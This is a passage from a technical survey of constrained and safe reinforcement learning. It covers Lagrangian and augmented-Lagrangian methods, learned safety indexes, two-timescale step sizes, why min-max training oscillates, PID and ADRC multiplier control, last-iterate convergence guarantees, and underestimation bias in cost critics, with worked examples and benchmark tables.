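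max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

The running example has only one state, but it shows what the quadratic term does. The policy now maximises

x − [max(0, λ + ρ(x − 0.5))² − λ²]/(2ρ)

With λ = 0 and ρ = 5, the best choice is x = 0.7. The excess is 0.2, so the new multiplier is 0 + 5 × 0.2 = 1. With λ = 1, x = 0.5 is now the only best choice. The purely quadratic penalty discussed earlier needed a permanent violation to keep the weight on cost high enough. Here the multiplier provides that weight, so the violation disappears.

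Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit point of the policies is optimal. But they assume that the network represents the multipliers exactly, that each round finds the best policy, and that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy. The last assumption is strong. Paternain and colleagues avoided it by working with occupancy measures, but the ALaM paper describes this approach as hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

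In experiments on eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight methods, including CRPO. In an ablation, replacing the regression with gradient ascent while keeping the quadratic penalty made training oscillate more and gave worse results, so the regression helps beyond the effect of the penalty. The area of high learned multipliers around each obstacle also grew with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake.

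### Learning the certificate as well

So far, the designer has supplied the cost. If the constraint comes from a certificate that is also being learned, training needs another level. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents one such algorithm, FAC-SIS. The paper describes earlier methods, which added the policy and certificate losses together or updated the policy and certificate in turn, as intuitive but lacking a solid theoretical basis.

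Their certificate is a "safety index" φ, which should be at most zero in safe states and should fall whenever it is positive:

φ(s′) < max(φ(s) − η_D, 0)

where η_D sets the required rate of decrease. For avoiding an obstacle at distance D, the index is

φ = σ + D_min^n − D^n − kḊ

where D_min is the smallest safe distance, Ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and training adjusts σ, n and k. The last term matters because distance alone says nothing about speed. Let D_min = 1, n = 1 and σ = 0, and suppose a car is 3 metres away and approaching at 4 metres per second. With k = 0 the index is −2, which signals safety even if the brakes can't stop the car in time. With k = 1 it is 2, so the car has to slow down.

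FAC-SIS solves a problem with three nested parts. The policy is updated fastest and maximises reward minus λ(s) times the violation of the condition above. The multiplier network is updated more slowly and raises λ(s) where violations persist. The safety index is updated slowest because a violation can come from either a poor policy or an index that sets a condition no action can satisfy. Once the policy and multipliers have settled, the remaining violations should come from states with the second problem. λ(s) has risen to its maximum in those states, so the shared loss pushes the index to change in exactly those states.

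Ma and colleagues claim that this shared loss has the same minimum as a loss that measures only the violations. Their proof treats the best policy's reward as a constant, although that reward depends on the index. If the maximum multiplier is large, violations still dominate the loss, and reward mainly affects the choice between indexes that work about equally well. They also prove convergence to a local optimum, again with step-size ratios that go to zero.

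In six simulated tasks with five seeds each, FAC-SIS was the only method to learn violation-free policies in all six, though it lost some reward in the goal-reaching tasks. It started from a formula for the safety index that the standard constrained methods lacked, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of that formula. In a separate test that better shows what learning adds, the initial index left the agent without a valid action in 15% of cases across 100 simulated trajectories, and the trained index did so in 1%.

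An index can always be satisfiable and still be too cautious, like a rule that keeps a robot arm motionless. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, address this with SafeMR, which adds a penalty on the size of the index:

a(σ + D_min)^n + bk

SafeMR updates the critic fastest, then the policy, the multipliers and finally the index. In an aircraft-avoidance task, it marked fewer states as unsafe than FAC-SIS did, including all the truly unsafe ones. But the new term keeps lowering the index even without violations, which Zheng and colleagues say rules out a theoretical convergence analysis. The designer must also choose a and b by hand, so the slowest update again relies on a fixed weighted sum.

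### Putting safety on the fast timescale

RCPO uses its slowest timescale to learn the multiplier that weights safety against reward. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) instead presents an algorithm that solves the safety problem on the fast timescale and the task on the slow one. This algorithm has no multiplier because it doesn't trade safety against performance.

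The agent has two controls, a regular one for the task and an emergency one for staying inside a safe set. Under fixed policies, the chance of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ for some Λ of at most 1. With Λ = 0.99, the chance of remaining safe for 100 steps is about 37%, and with Λ = 0.999 it is about 90%. The method chooses the emergency control that makes Λ as large as possible under the worst regular control for safety. This is also a max-min problem, but the minimum is over the regular control instead of a multiplier.

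The chance of surviving is a product of per-step chances, which equals the exponential of a sum of logarithms. This makes the problem one of "risk-sensitive" control, where the objective is the expected exponential of a total cost. A version of Q-learning can solve it. Each update moves the value of a state and a pair of actions towards the value of the next state, or towards zero if the next state is unsafe.

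The regular control minimises average task cost on the slow timescale. It learns from transitions reweighted by how likely each next state is to lead to long-term survival, so it plans as though the system will stay safe forever.

Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency values converge. They also prove that the limiting emergency policy always keeps the system in the safe set, under the demanding condition that some emergency policy can do so whatever the regular control does. This guarantee holds only in the exact limit, not during exploration or after any finite amount of training. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every pair of actions in every safe state, including pairs that lead straight to failure. It also covers only finite sets of states and actions, with values stored in a table.

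### Step sizes in theory and in practice

Most of these proofs rely on the ratio of step sizes shrinking to zero, which happens slowly. With the step sizes of 1/k and 1/k^0.8 suggested above, the multiplier's step is still 6% of the actor's after a million updates. The multiplier may also take a very long time to reach the right value. If "fast" earned a reward of 10 in the running example, the correct multiplier λ would be 10. With an excess cost of 0.5 and steps of 1/k, λ would need about 272 million updates to reach it from zero.

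In practice, researchers use learning rates that are fixed or change on a simple schedule, and they often update the slower quantities less often. In the robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for the actor and 0.0000005 for the multiplier, a ratio of 600. A million decay steps would reduce the multiplier's rate by only 0.1%. The critic's rate was half the actor's, although the theory requires the critic's rate to be the highest.

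FAC-SIS updates its policy every 3 steps, its multipliers every 12 and its safety index every 24. The policy's learning rate falls during training from 0.00003 to 0.000001, while the multipliers' rate stays at 0.000005. With the update intervals included, the policy starts about 24 times as fast as the multipliers but ends slightly slower, whereas the proof requires this ratio to grow without limit. ALaM keeps both learning rates fixed and takes five multiplier steps after every 200 policy steps, so its policy is about 400 times as fast as its multiplier throughout. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the same learning rate can change one network's output much more than another's.

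## Why do min-max methods oscillate, and what stops it?

A min-max method can fail to converge even when every value estimate is exact and every step is tiny. We can see why in the running example, where the updates are simple enough to solve by hand.

### Circling the solution

If the policy and the multiplier share the same very small step size, x and λ follow

dx/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = x − 0.5

The solution is x = 0.5 and λ = 1. Suppose training starts at x = 0.9 and λ = 1. The cost is too high, so λ rises and x falls. By the time x is back at 0.5, λ has reached 1.4, so x keeps falling until it reaches 0.1. By then λ is back at 1 and still falling. λ reaches 0.6 as x climbs through 0.5, then both return to their starting values and the cycle repeats.

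The path is a circle. The squared distance from the solution is (x − 0.5)² + (λ − 1)², and its rate of change is

2(x − 0.5)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(x − 0.5) = 0

The cause is a delay. λ adds up past violations, so it peaks just as the violation ends.

Real algorithms take finite steps, which can turn the circle into an outward spiral. If x and λ are both updated from each other's old values, each step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle. A step size of η multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles every 139 steps until x hits 0 or 1. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on stop the growth but not the circling. If the pair starts close enough to the solution that x never hits 0 or 1, the distance levels off at 1.92 times its initial value. Updating in turn, so that λ uses the new x, keeps the pair close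 to the circle, so it neither converges to the solution nor spirals away from it.

### Two ways to add the same damping

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. Near the solution, a penalty of strength ρ changes the policy's equation to

dx/dt = 1 − λ − ρ(x − 0.5)

and leaves the multiplier's equation alone. The squared distance now changes at a rate of −2ρ(x − 0.5)², so it shrinks whenever x is away from 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, each turn around the solution cuts the distance by about 80%. With finite simultaneous steps and moderate ρ, the path spirals inwards if ρ is larger than η.

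Another remedy keeps the Lagrangian unchanged but replaces λ in the policy update with λ + K(x − 0.5), so the weight depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. Control engineers call the added part a proportional term. Substituting the new weight for λ in dx/dt = 1 − λ gives the equation above with K in place of ρ, so the two remedies add the same damping when K = ρ.

Too much damping can slow convergence. With ρ = 10, x no longer oscillates, but the remaining error shrinks by only about 10% per unit of time. The penalty holds x close to 0.5, so the violation is small and λ changes slowly.

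### Which variable should be slow?

If the policy has step size a and the multiplier has step size b, then without damping the circle becomes an ellipse, and x swings √(a/b) times as far as λ. With a/b = 600, the ratio Tessler and colleagues used on their robots, x would swing about 24 times as far. The usual arrangement, a fast policy and a slow multiplier, therefore puts most of the oscillation into the policy.

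*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues against that arrangement. Szepesvári simulates the mirror image of the running example with step sizes of 1/k for one variable and 1/√k for the other, and only the variable with the smaller steps converges. The ellipse gives rough sizes for the swings. If the policy is slow, λ swings between about 0 and 2, while x is within about 0.1 of the solution after 10,000 updates and 0.03 after a million. If the multiplier is slow, λ is within about 0.05 of its correct value after 10,000 updates, but x still swings across the full range from 0 to 1. Szepesvári concludes that a slow multiplier "just cannot work", although almost every two-timescale paper on CMDPs uses one.

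Tessler and colleagues conclude that RCPO's policy and multiplier converge to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint, but their theorem doesn't cover the running example or any other CMDP in which every optimal policy has to randomise. The example meets the conditions they list: values are bounded, the only local minimum of the cost is the feasible policy x = 0, and the designer can choose suitable step sizes. But the theorem also relies on standard results about two-timescale methods, which require the policy's resting point for each λ to be unique and to move continuously as λ changes. In the example, that point jumps at λ = 1, where every x is a resting point.

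The "just cannot work" objection doesn't apply to every problem, though. With the "medium" action from the section on weighted sums (reward 0.7, cost 0.5), a slow multiplier works under a limit of 0.5. λ rises from 0 until it passes 0.6, when the policy switches to "medium". The cost then equals the limit, so λ stops changing. A robot that can reduce its torque in small amounts may be closer to this case than to the two-action case, which would help explain why most of RCPO's robots ended near their limit.

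Szepesvári's own proposal, a slow policy with a fast multiplier, also lacks a convergence proof, which he lists as an open problem. He motivates the proposal with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if λ is always the worst multiplier for the current policy, the policy can follow the gradient of the Lagrangian as though λ were fixed. But the theorem applies only if that worst multiplier is finite, and in the running example it is infinite whenever x is above 0.5. Szepesvári acknowledges that the theorem's conditions fail. With a cap on λ, a very fast multiplier would jump between zero and the cap, which is close to CRPO's switch between reward steps and cost steps. He suggests that others prefer a slow multiplier because it lets them reuse any standard algorithm for the policy.

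### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. In the monitoring problem from the last section, an agent must divide its time between a base and two sites, and no fixed combination of rewards singles out the right policy. They give the policy λ as an extra input. This works because λ can be treated as part of the state, since its next value depends only on its current value and on what the agent has just done.

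Training samples values of the multiplier λ and never runs its update rule, so the designer can use any standard method. At deployment, λ starts at zero and begins to change.

In the running example, the trained policy chooses "fast" if λ is below 1 and "slow" otherwise. With η = 0.3 and an update after every action, the agent chooses "fast" seven times, which raises λ to 1.05, and then alternates between "slow" and "fast". This is the agent with memory from the first section, which reached the right average without randomising, and λ is its memory. The first seven actions have a total cost of 7, which is 3.5 more than the limit allows. The agent never fully offsets this excess, but after 1,000 actions it adds less than 0.004 to the average cost. A larger η reduces the excess but also lowers the guaranteed reward.

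An agent trained this way has already learned both behaviours, so on the three-location problem its policy changed in the same rollout in which the multiplier crossed 1. Ordinary primal-dual training showed a long delay on the same problem.

The method requires the agent to measure its costs after deployment and to run long enough for good and bad stretches to balance. The designer also has to train over a range of λ that covers the values that will arise in deployment. The harder test, with four regions to monitor, had no task reward, so it shows that the agent can meet several requirements at once but not how much reward it gives up to do so.

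### Treating the multiplier as a controller

Most designers want to stop the oscillation instead. The standard multiplier is what engineers call an integral controller, since its value is a running sum of past errors. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed replacing it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry. If g is the current excess cost, the rule is

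λ = max(0, K_p·g + K_i·(sum of past g) + K_d·(rate of change of g))

The proportional term gives the damping derived above. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. In the running example, a derivative term alone would slow x down, so each cycle would take longer but stay the same size. The derivative term helps more if the policy has momentum and keeps moving after λ changes. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't produce huge policy steps.

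Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID gains that suit one task often fail on another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to change the multiplier.

Early in training, a policy's cost may be far over the limit d, and forcing it down at once makes λ overshoot. One change is to use a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and falls to d without oscillating, at a speed the designer chooses.

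The other change is to add an observer, which continually estimates how much everything other than λ, such as noise and changes in the policy, affects the cost. The controller then cancels the estimated effect. A formula sets the observer's minimum speed from recent changes in the measured cost.

Written out, the rule is

λ = K_p·e + K_i·(sum of past e) + K_d·(rate of change of e) − (acceleration of r)

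where e is the cost minus the target r. If r stays at d, this is just the PID rule. The observer therefore amounts to a way of setting the PID gains, and the moving target is the only new part of the formula.

The table gives the percentage of training in which the constraint was violated, for four base algorithms on two simulated driving tasks.

| Base algorithm | CarPush: integral | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: integral | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
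|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the fewest violations in all eight comparisons, and PID beat the plain integral rule in seven. The gains on RacecarGoal were small for DDPG and TD3, the two algorithms that learn from stored data. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for PPO with ADRC on RacecarGoal.

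An ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal supports the view that the moving target matters. The full method had violations 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the adaptive observer gain, and 79% for PID. Zhang and colleagues also measured the finished policies on a simulated swimmer. ADRC cut violations from 28% to 14% with PPO, at about the same reward, and from 38% to 12% with TRPO, at a higher reward.

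The paper's sensitivity tests suggest that ADRC still needs tuning by hand, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid that. When one of the remaining gains went from 0.01 to 1, violations with PPO rose from 20% to 70%. The paper also proves that ADRC tracks disturbances better than an integral controller, but only within a simplified model in which λ acts directly on the acceleration of the cost. (As printed, a higher λ pushes the cost up in this model. The update rule is correct if that sign is reversed.) Whether a neural network's training behaves like the model has to be tested by experiment.

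### Why the older guarantees cover averages

Over one full turn of the circle, x averages exactly 0.5 and λ averages exactly 1. An algorithm can therefore have a perfect average while its current policy swings between 0.1 and 0.9. Most early guarantees for min-max methods cover only the average performance during training, or a "mixture policy" that picks one of the saved policies at random.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, point out that such averages conceal the oscillation. They also criticize older proofs that training eventually converges, because those proofs allow any amount of overshoot in any finite time. Storage is not the only problem with a mixture, since the policy drawn for use may be far over the limit.

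Ding and colleagues give two algorithms with guarantees for the last iterate. Both update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed.

Their optimistic method corrects each step using the change in the gradient since the previous step, commonly by replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This damps the oscillation without changing the solution. In the running example with η = 0.1, it turns growth of 0.5% per step into shrinkage of 0.5% per step.

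Their regularised method changes the problem itself. It rewards the policy for randomness, with an entropy bonus of weight τ, and it pulls the multiplier towards zero:

λ ← λ + η(J_c(π) − d − τλ)

The altered problem has exactly one solution, and the updates pull both variables towards it. This solution is biased, because λ stops changing only when the excess cost equals τλ. In the running example, τ = 0.1 gives x = 0.596, which is 19% over the limit, and τ = 0.01 gives 0.51. A designer can compensate by training with a stricter limit. With τ = 0.01 and a limit of 0.49, x settles at almost exactly 0.5. Ding and colleagues note that if the constraint is tightened in this way, the final policy from either of their methods can avoid any violation.

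### A slow multiplier that works

An entropy bonus also fixes the arrangement that Szepesvári criticised, because it gives each λ a single best policy that changes smoothly as λ changes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Their basic algorithm repeatedly finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and then takes one multiplier step.

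In the last section, a multiplier step of 0.3 made x jump between 0 and 1 forever. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the same step size reduces the error in λ by about 75% per update near the solution. A weight of 0.01 distorts the reward less but makes the best policy ten times as sensitive to λ, so the multiplier step must be below 0.08 or the oscillation returns. Reducing the bias therefore requires smaller multiplier steps.

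In one of the paper's theorems, the step size for a single constraint is τ(1 − γ)³, which is 10⁻⁸ when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

Solving for a nearly optimal policy at each λ is slow, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version with one policy step per multiplier step. Their proof tracks the gap between the current policy and the best one for the current λ. Each policy step narrows this gap, and each multiplier step widens it again by changing the best policy. If the multiplier moves slowly enough, the gap stays small. This is timescale separation in the usual order, with entropy providing the continuity that the running example lacked.

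The same research group also proved a last-iterate guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm solves the penalised problem more accurately in each round, then updates λ. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, and round t takes about t² policy steps, so the total is about 1/ε⁶ policy steps.

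The policy steps are harder to analyse than usual because the weight on cost depends on the current violation. The effective reward therefore changes as the policy learns, so the Bellman equation for a fixed reward doesn't apply directly. The proof instead rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures, in which the penalised objective is concave. The algorithm doesn't need to compute these measures.

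### What last-iterate guarantees cost

The methods described so far assume exact gradients. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, drop that assumption. Their agent has to explore an unknown environment. It uses the same two regularisers as Ding and colleagues, and it deliberately overestimates values where data are scarce, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions.

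For problems small enough to store in a table, Tran and colleagues bound the number of episodes at about 1/ε⁶, compared with about 1/ε¹⁴ for the best earlier bound. Much of the improvement comes from a more precise analysis of the bias. The earlier analysis required a cap on λ that grew as the target error shrank, and a τ proportional to ε². Tran and colleagues keep the cap fixed and show that the regularised solution violates the limit by exactly τλ, as in the running example. They can then choose τ proportional to ε, which allows larger steps.

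The table compares these guarantees. "Error" means both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit. The rates omit logarithmic factors and constants, and those given in gradient steps assume exact gradients.

| Method | Policy covered | Work to reach error ε | Effect of halving ε | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised (Ding and colleagues) | Last iterate | 1/ε⁶ gradient steps | 64 times the work | Episodes can start in any state; every action keeps a minimum probability |
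| Optimistic (Ding and colleagues) | Last iterate | log(1/ε) gradient steps | A fixed number of extra steps | Episodes can start in any state; constants may be unbounded |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | Last iterate | 1/ε⁶ gradient steps | 64 times the work | Episodes can start in any state |
| Entropy, policy nearly solved for each λ (Lu and colleagues) | Policy computed from the final λ | 1/ε² gradient steps | 4 times the work | Some policy meets every limit with slack |
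| Entropy, one policy step per λ (Lu and colleagues) | Policy computed from the final λ | 1/ε^3.5 gradient steps | 11 times the work | Same, plus a good initial policy |
| Online regularised (Tran and colleagues) | Last iterate | 1/ε⁶ episodes | 64 times the work | Some policy meets every limit with slack; values stored in a table |

The optimistic method seems far ahead of the others, but its hidden constants depend on the problem and have no general bound. The condition on starting states is also more restrictive than it seems. A robot that always begins an episode standing up doesn't satisfy it, and the augmented Lagrangian's bound gets much worse when some states are very unlikely starting points. The entropy methods' main theoretical advance is to remove this condition. Ding and colleagues say that their methods extend readily to several constraints, but Lu and colleagues list the guarantees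 as covering only one.

The constants also matter. Tran and colleagues' bound includes the number of steps per episode raised to the sixteenth power, so for episodes of just ten steps, that factor alone is 10¹⁶. The bound shows what the difficulty depends on, but it is too large to use for planning a training run.

When the policy is not stored as a table, the guarantees depend on how well the policy class can represent each ideal update. For policies built from a fixed set of features, the augmented Lagrangian result requires a representation error of order ε¹⁶, while the entropy result requires only order ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, these are 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁴. None of these theorems covers a neural network trained in the usual way.

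The experiments agree with the theory on small problems. On a grid world with a cliff, the augmented Lagrangian method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. Tran and colleagues trained agents for 15,000 policy updates on a small artificial problem that they could solve exactly. Across 30 random seeds, regularisation substantially reduced the fluctuations.

### Avoiding violations during training

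A guarantee for the last iterate doesn't cover the policies that came before it, which also matter if training takes place on a real machine. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, runs only policies that satisfy the limits.

The algorithm uses high estimates of reward to encourage exploration and high estimates of cost to stay safe. Suppose the true cost of "fast" in the running example were 0.8, and the agent knew only that the cost was at most 1. The agent could safely start at x = 0.5. As data lowered its upper estimate of the cost towards 0.8, the agent could raise x towards 0.625 without ever exceeding the limit.

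The agent also needs a safe policy to start from. Li and colleagues assume that it knows one that meets every limit with a margin, and knows how large each margin is. A cautious hand-written driving controller might qualify. If the agent knows the policy but not the margins, it can estimate them conservatively and keep the guarantee. If it knows neither, it has to accept some violations at first, but their total stays bounded however long training lasts.

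After T episodes, the reward objective is within about 1/√T of the best safe value. To get the policy with this guarantee, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures of the policies it has run and converts the average into a single policy, which avoids the drawbacks of a mixture. Because cost is linear in occupancy measures, averaging safe policies this way gives another safe policy. The conversion needs a finite table of states and actions, so it can't be used with a neural network.

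"Zero violation" here still refers to expected cost, even for the paper's stepwise limits, so single episodes can still go over.

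## How do constraint terms distort value estimates?

The oscillations in the last section occur even when every value is exact. In practice, critics are networks trained by bootstrapping, and a constraint can distort their estimates. It can change the critic's target, lead the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, add a term to the critic's loss, or change the layers and data the critic learns from. Several experiments have measured the underestimation of cost, but there is much less direct evidence on the other effects. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results.

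### A target that moves with the multiplier

RCPO trains one critic on the penalised reward r − λc, so the correct value estimate changes whenever λ does. If a robot uses 25% of its maximum torque at every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is 0.25/0.01 = 25. When λ rises by 0.05, the true value immediately falls by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, but the critic's estimate is still the old value. Each full round of bootstrapped updates removes only 1% of the error, so halving it takes 69 rounds. If λ keeps rising by 0.001 per round, the error approaches 2.5 instead of zero.

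The error also differs between actions. Each action's error is the change in λ times its discounted cost, so after λ rises, the critic overvalues actions most when their discounted cost is highest. In effect, the actor is using an out-of-date λ. This lengthens the delay between a violation and the policy's response, and that delay makes min-max methods circle.

Training separate critics for reward and cost avoids the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the usual design in safe actor-critic methods. λ then enters only where the actor combines the two estimates, so a new λ takes effect at once. Both critics still have to keep up with the changing policy. An algorithm that reuses old data should also store r and c separately, because a stored value of r − λc would keep the old λ in the targets.

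A slow multiplier keeps the error of a single critic small, but not if the algorithm adds a quadratic penalty, because the weight on cost then depends on the current violation. With a penalty strength of 10, a change of 0.1 in the estimated cost changes the weight by 1. If the discounted cost is 25, this would immediately make a single critic's estimate wrong by 25.

### Minimising cost favours underestimates

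A multiplier above zero makes the policy favour actions with low estimated costs, so it tends to pick actions whose costs are underestimated, as in the offline methods described earlier. Bootstrapping can turn these small errors into a large bias.

Suppose two actions both cost 1 per step and γ = 0.9, so the true discounted cost is 10. Each estimate has a fresh error of +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.5 too low three times out of four and 0.5 too high otherwise, so on average it is 0.25 too low. The policy picks that action, and bootstrapping puts its estimate into the next target. The average estimate Q settles where

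Q = 1 + 0.9(Q − 0.25)

which gives Q = 7.75. A limit of 8 looks satisfied, although the true cost is 25% above it. Each update introduces an error of only 0.225, but bootstrapping multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here and would be 100 with γ = 0.99.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same effect makes reward estimates too high. The TD3 algorithm counters it by training two critics and using the lower estimate. For a cost, the cautious choice is the higher estimate. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) nevertheless uses the lower of two cost critics in its training targets, to prevent overestimation. With the errors above, taking the lower estimate would reduce the result to 7.75 even if the policy ignored cost.

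If the algorithm instead takes the higher of two critics' estimates for each action, and the policy picks the action with the lower result, the estimate settles at about 10.6, which is slightly cautious. But this requires the critics' errors to be independent. If both critics make the same errors, the estimate is 7.75 again.

### Why errors in cost matter more than errors in reward

CRPO needs accurate cost estimates because it compares them with a limit, whereas its reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about multiplier methods, which also compare the estimated cost with the limit when they update the multiplier λ. λ stops changing when the two are equal, so a constant bias never averages out. If the critic always underestimates the cost by 2.25 and the limit is 8, training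 settles at a true cost of 10.25.

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a time limit made an agent's choices much more sensitive to errors in value estimates. The agent chose among ten policies for a treasure-hunting submarine, which differed in the treasure they collected and the time they took. The researchers added the same error to every estimate of both objectives and repeated the choice 1,000 times for each decision rule. When the agent used a weighted sum, the error never changed its choice. When it took the most treasure among policies that met the time limit, even a very small error caused many wrong choices, and with larger errors almost all choices were wrong.

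In one case the time limit was 13, and a policy that took 14 appeared to take 11.5, which moved it from eighth place to first. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but fewer than the rule with the limit. The researchers added these errors by hand, so the experiment measures how sensitive the rules are to errors, not how large the errors are in real training.

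Discounting can also make a seemingly small error important. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert a limit on an episode's total cost into a limit on the critic's estimate by multiplying it by

(1 − γ^T)/(T(1 − γ))

where T is the episode length. In their navigation tasks, with T = 400 and γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 per episode becomes a limit of about 1 on the critic's estimate. If the critic is too low by 0.5, it therefore accepts episodes with a cost of about 15.

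A constant bias in the critic affects λ only if the algorithm uses the critic to update λ. RCPO instead updates λ from the measured cost of complete episodes. Algorithms that learn from stored data often use the critic for this update, because most stored episodes come from earlier policies.

### Measured underestimation and the CAL algorithm

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC. During training on two simulated tasks, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. The critic's estimates were far too low, and the policies often broke the cost limit.

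Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics on the same data with different initial weights. Like DRCORL, the offline method described earlier, it estimates cost as the mean of the critics' predictions plus k times their standard deviation, with k = 0.5 in most tasks. Averaging several critics also reduces the noise that the policy can exploit.

The standard deviation only measures how much the critics disagree, so it misses any error they share. If every critic estimated 7.75 and the true value was 10, CAL would add no margin.

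A margin also reduces reward. In the running example, if the estimate is 0.1 per step above the true cost, the policy stops at x = 0.4 instead of 0.5 and loses 20% of the achievable reward. CAL is designed to recover this loss as training continues. It adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which damps oscillation and keeps the policy near one solution. The agent then collects more data around that solution, the critics' estimates differ less, and the margin shrinks.

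The measurements partly confirm this. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, CAL's estimate started above the true cost and gradually approached it. On PointButton2, where a robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles, the estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, so the margin was missing when the agent had learned least about the dangers. Wu and colleagues attribute the missing margin to how rare costs are in that task, which makes them hard to learn.

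The ablations show what each part contributes:

- With k = 0, violations rose considerably, and on two button-pressing tasks the final policies still broke the limit. A very large k reduced reward.
- Without the quadratic penalty, reward and cost oscillated severely. A very strong penalty slowed the improvement in reward.
- Using the margin without the penalty led to more violations and larger swings in cost, even with a much larger k.

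Across the benchmark tasks, with six seeds each, CAL learned faster than three other methods that reuse stored data, including SAC-Lag with a PID-controlled multiplier. It needed far fewer samples to reach rewards and costs similar to those of the best methods that use only fresh data. One of those methods, which uses a logarithmic barrier, earned more reward on several navigation tasks but did worse on the simulated robots. None of them met the limit on every task.

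CAL makes 20 updates per environment step in most tasks, far more than competing methods normally make. When Wu and colleagues gave the competing methods more updates, those methods earned higher rewards but did not satisfy the constraints any better. Extra training on the same data therefore doesn't remove the bias by itself.

They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for 47,244 advertisers and has to meet each one's target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the third week, 18.2% of CAL's results missed the target, compared with 20.9% to 23.1% for four other methods. In the fourth week, CAL missed 17.3%, and the other methods missed 19.5% to 23.1%. CAL also brought in the highest payments. This is useful evidence from outside simulation, but it tests the whole algorithm, and even CAL often missed the targets.

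### Remembering dangerous states

The bias also occurs in algorithms that train on fresh data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports it in two such methods, the PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the size and predicted cost of each policy update. In several environments, both methods' cost estimates were consistently below the true values, which were calculated from 1,000 episodes of the current policy.

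Their method, MICE, raises the estimate near known dangers instead of wherever critics disagree. It stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For a new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and gives each one a similarity score of

ξ/(distance² + ξ)

with ξ = 0.001. An identical state scores 1, and a state at distance 0.1 scores 0.09. The square root of the total, after normalisation, becomes an "intrinsic cost", which MICE multiplies by a weight β and adds to the real cost in the critic's target.

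This can make the estimate too high near a hazard, but Gao and colleagues argue that such errors spread less than underestimates do. A policy avoids actions with high estimated costs, so their values seldom enter the targets of other states, whereas it chooses actions with low estimated costs and carries their errors into those targets. But an overestimate can last longer, because the agent rarely collects the data that would correct it.

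To limit overestimation, MICE compares the critic with sampled costs, raising β when the estimate is too low and lowering it when the estimate is too high. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at update n. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 at update 100 and below 0.01 at update 500. As written, the intrinsic cost therefore shrinks toward zero even if the bias remains. The paper's proof that the critic converges depends on this decay, so it doesn't show that MICE corrects the bias of a neural network critic.

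The experiments are more convincing. On four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robot tasks, with six seeds each, MICE had fewer violations than its baselines and generally similar or higher reward. On the robot tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its measured bias approached zero. The paper presents these results mainly as curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

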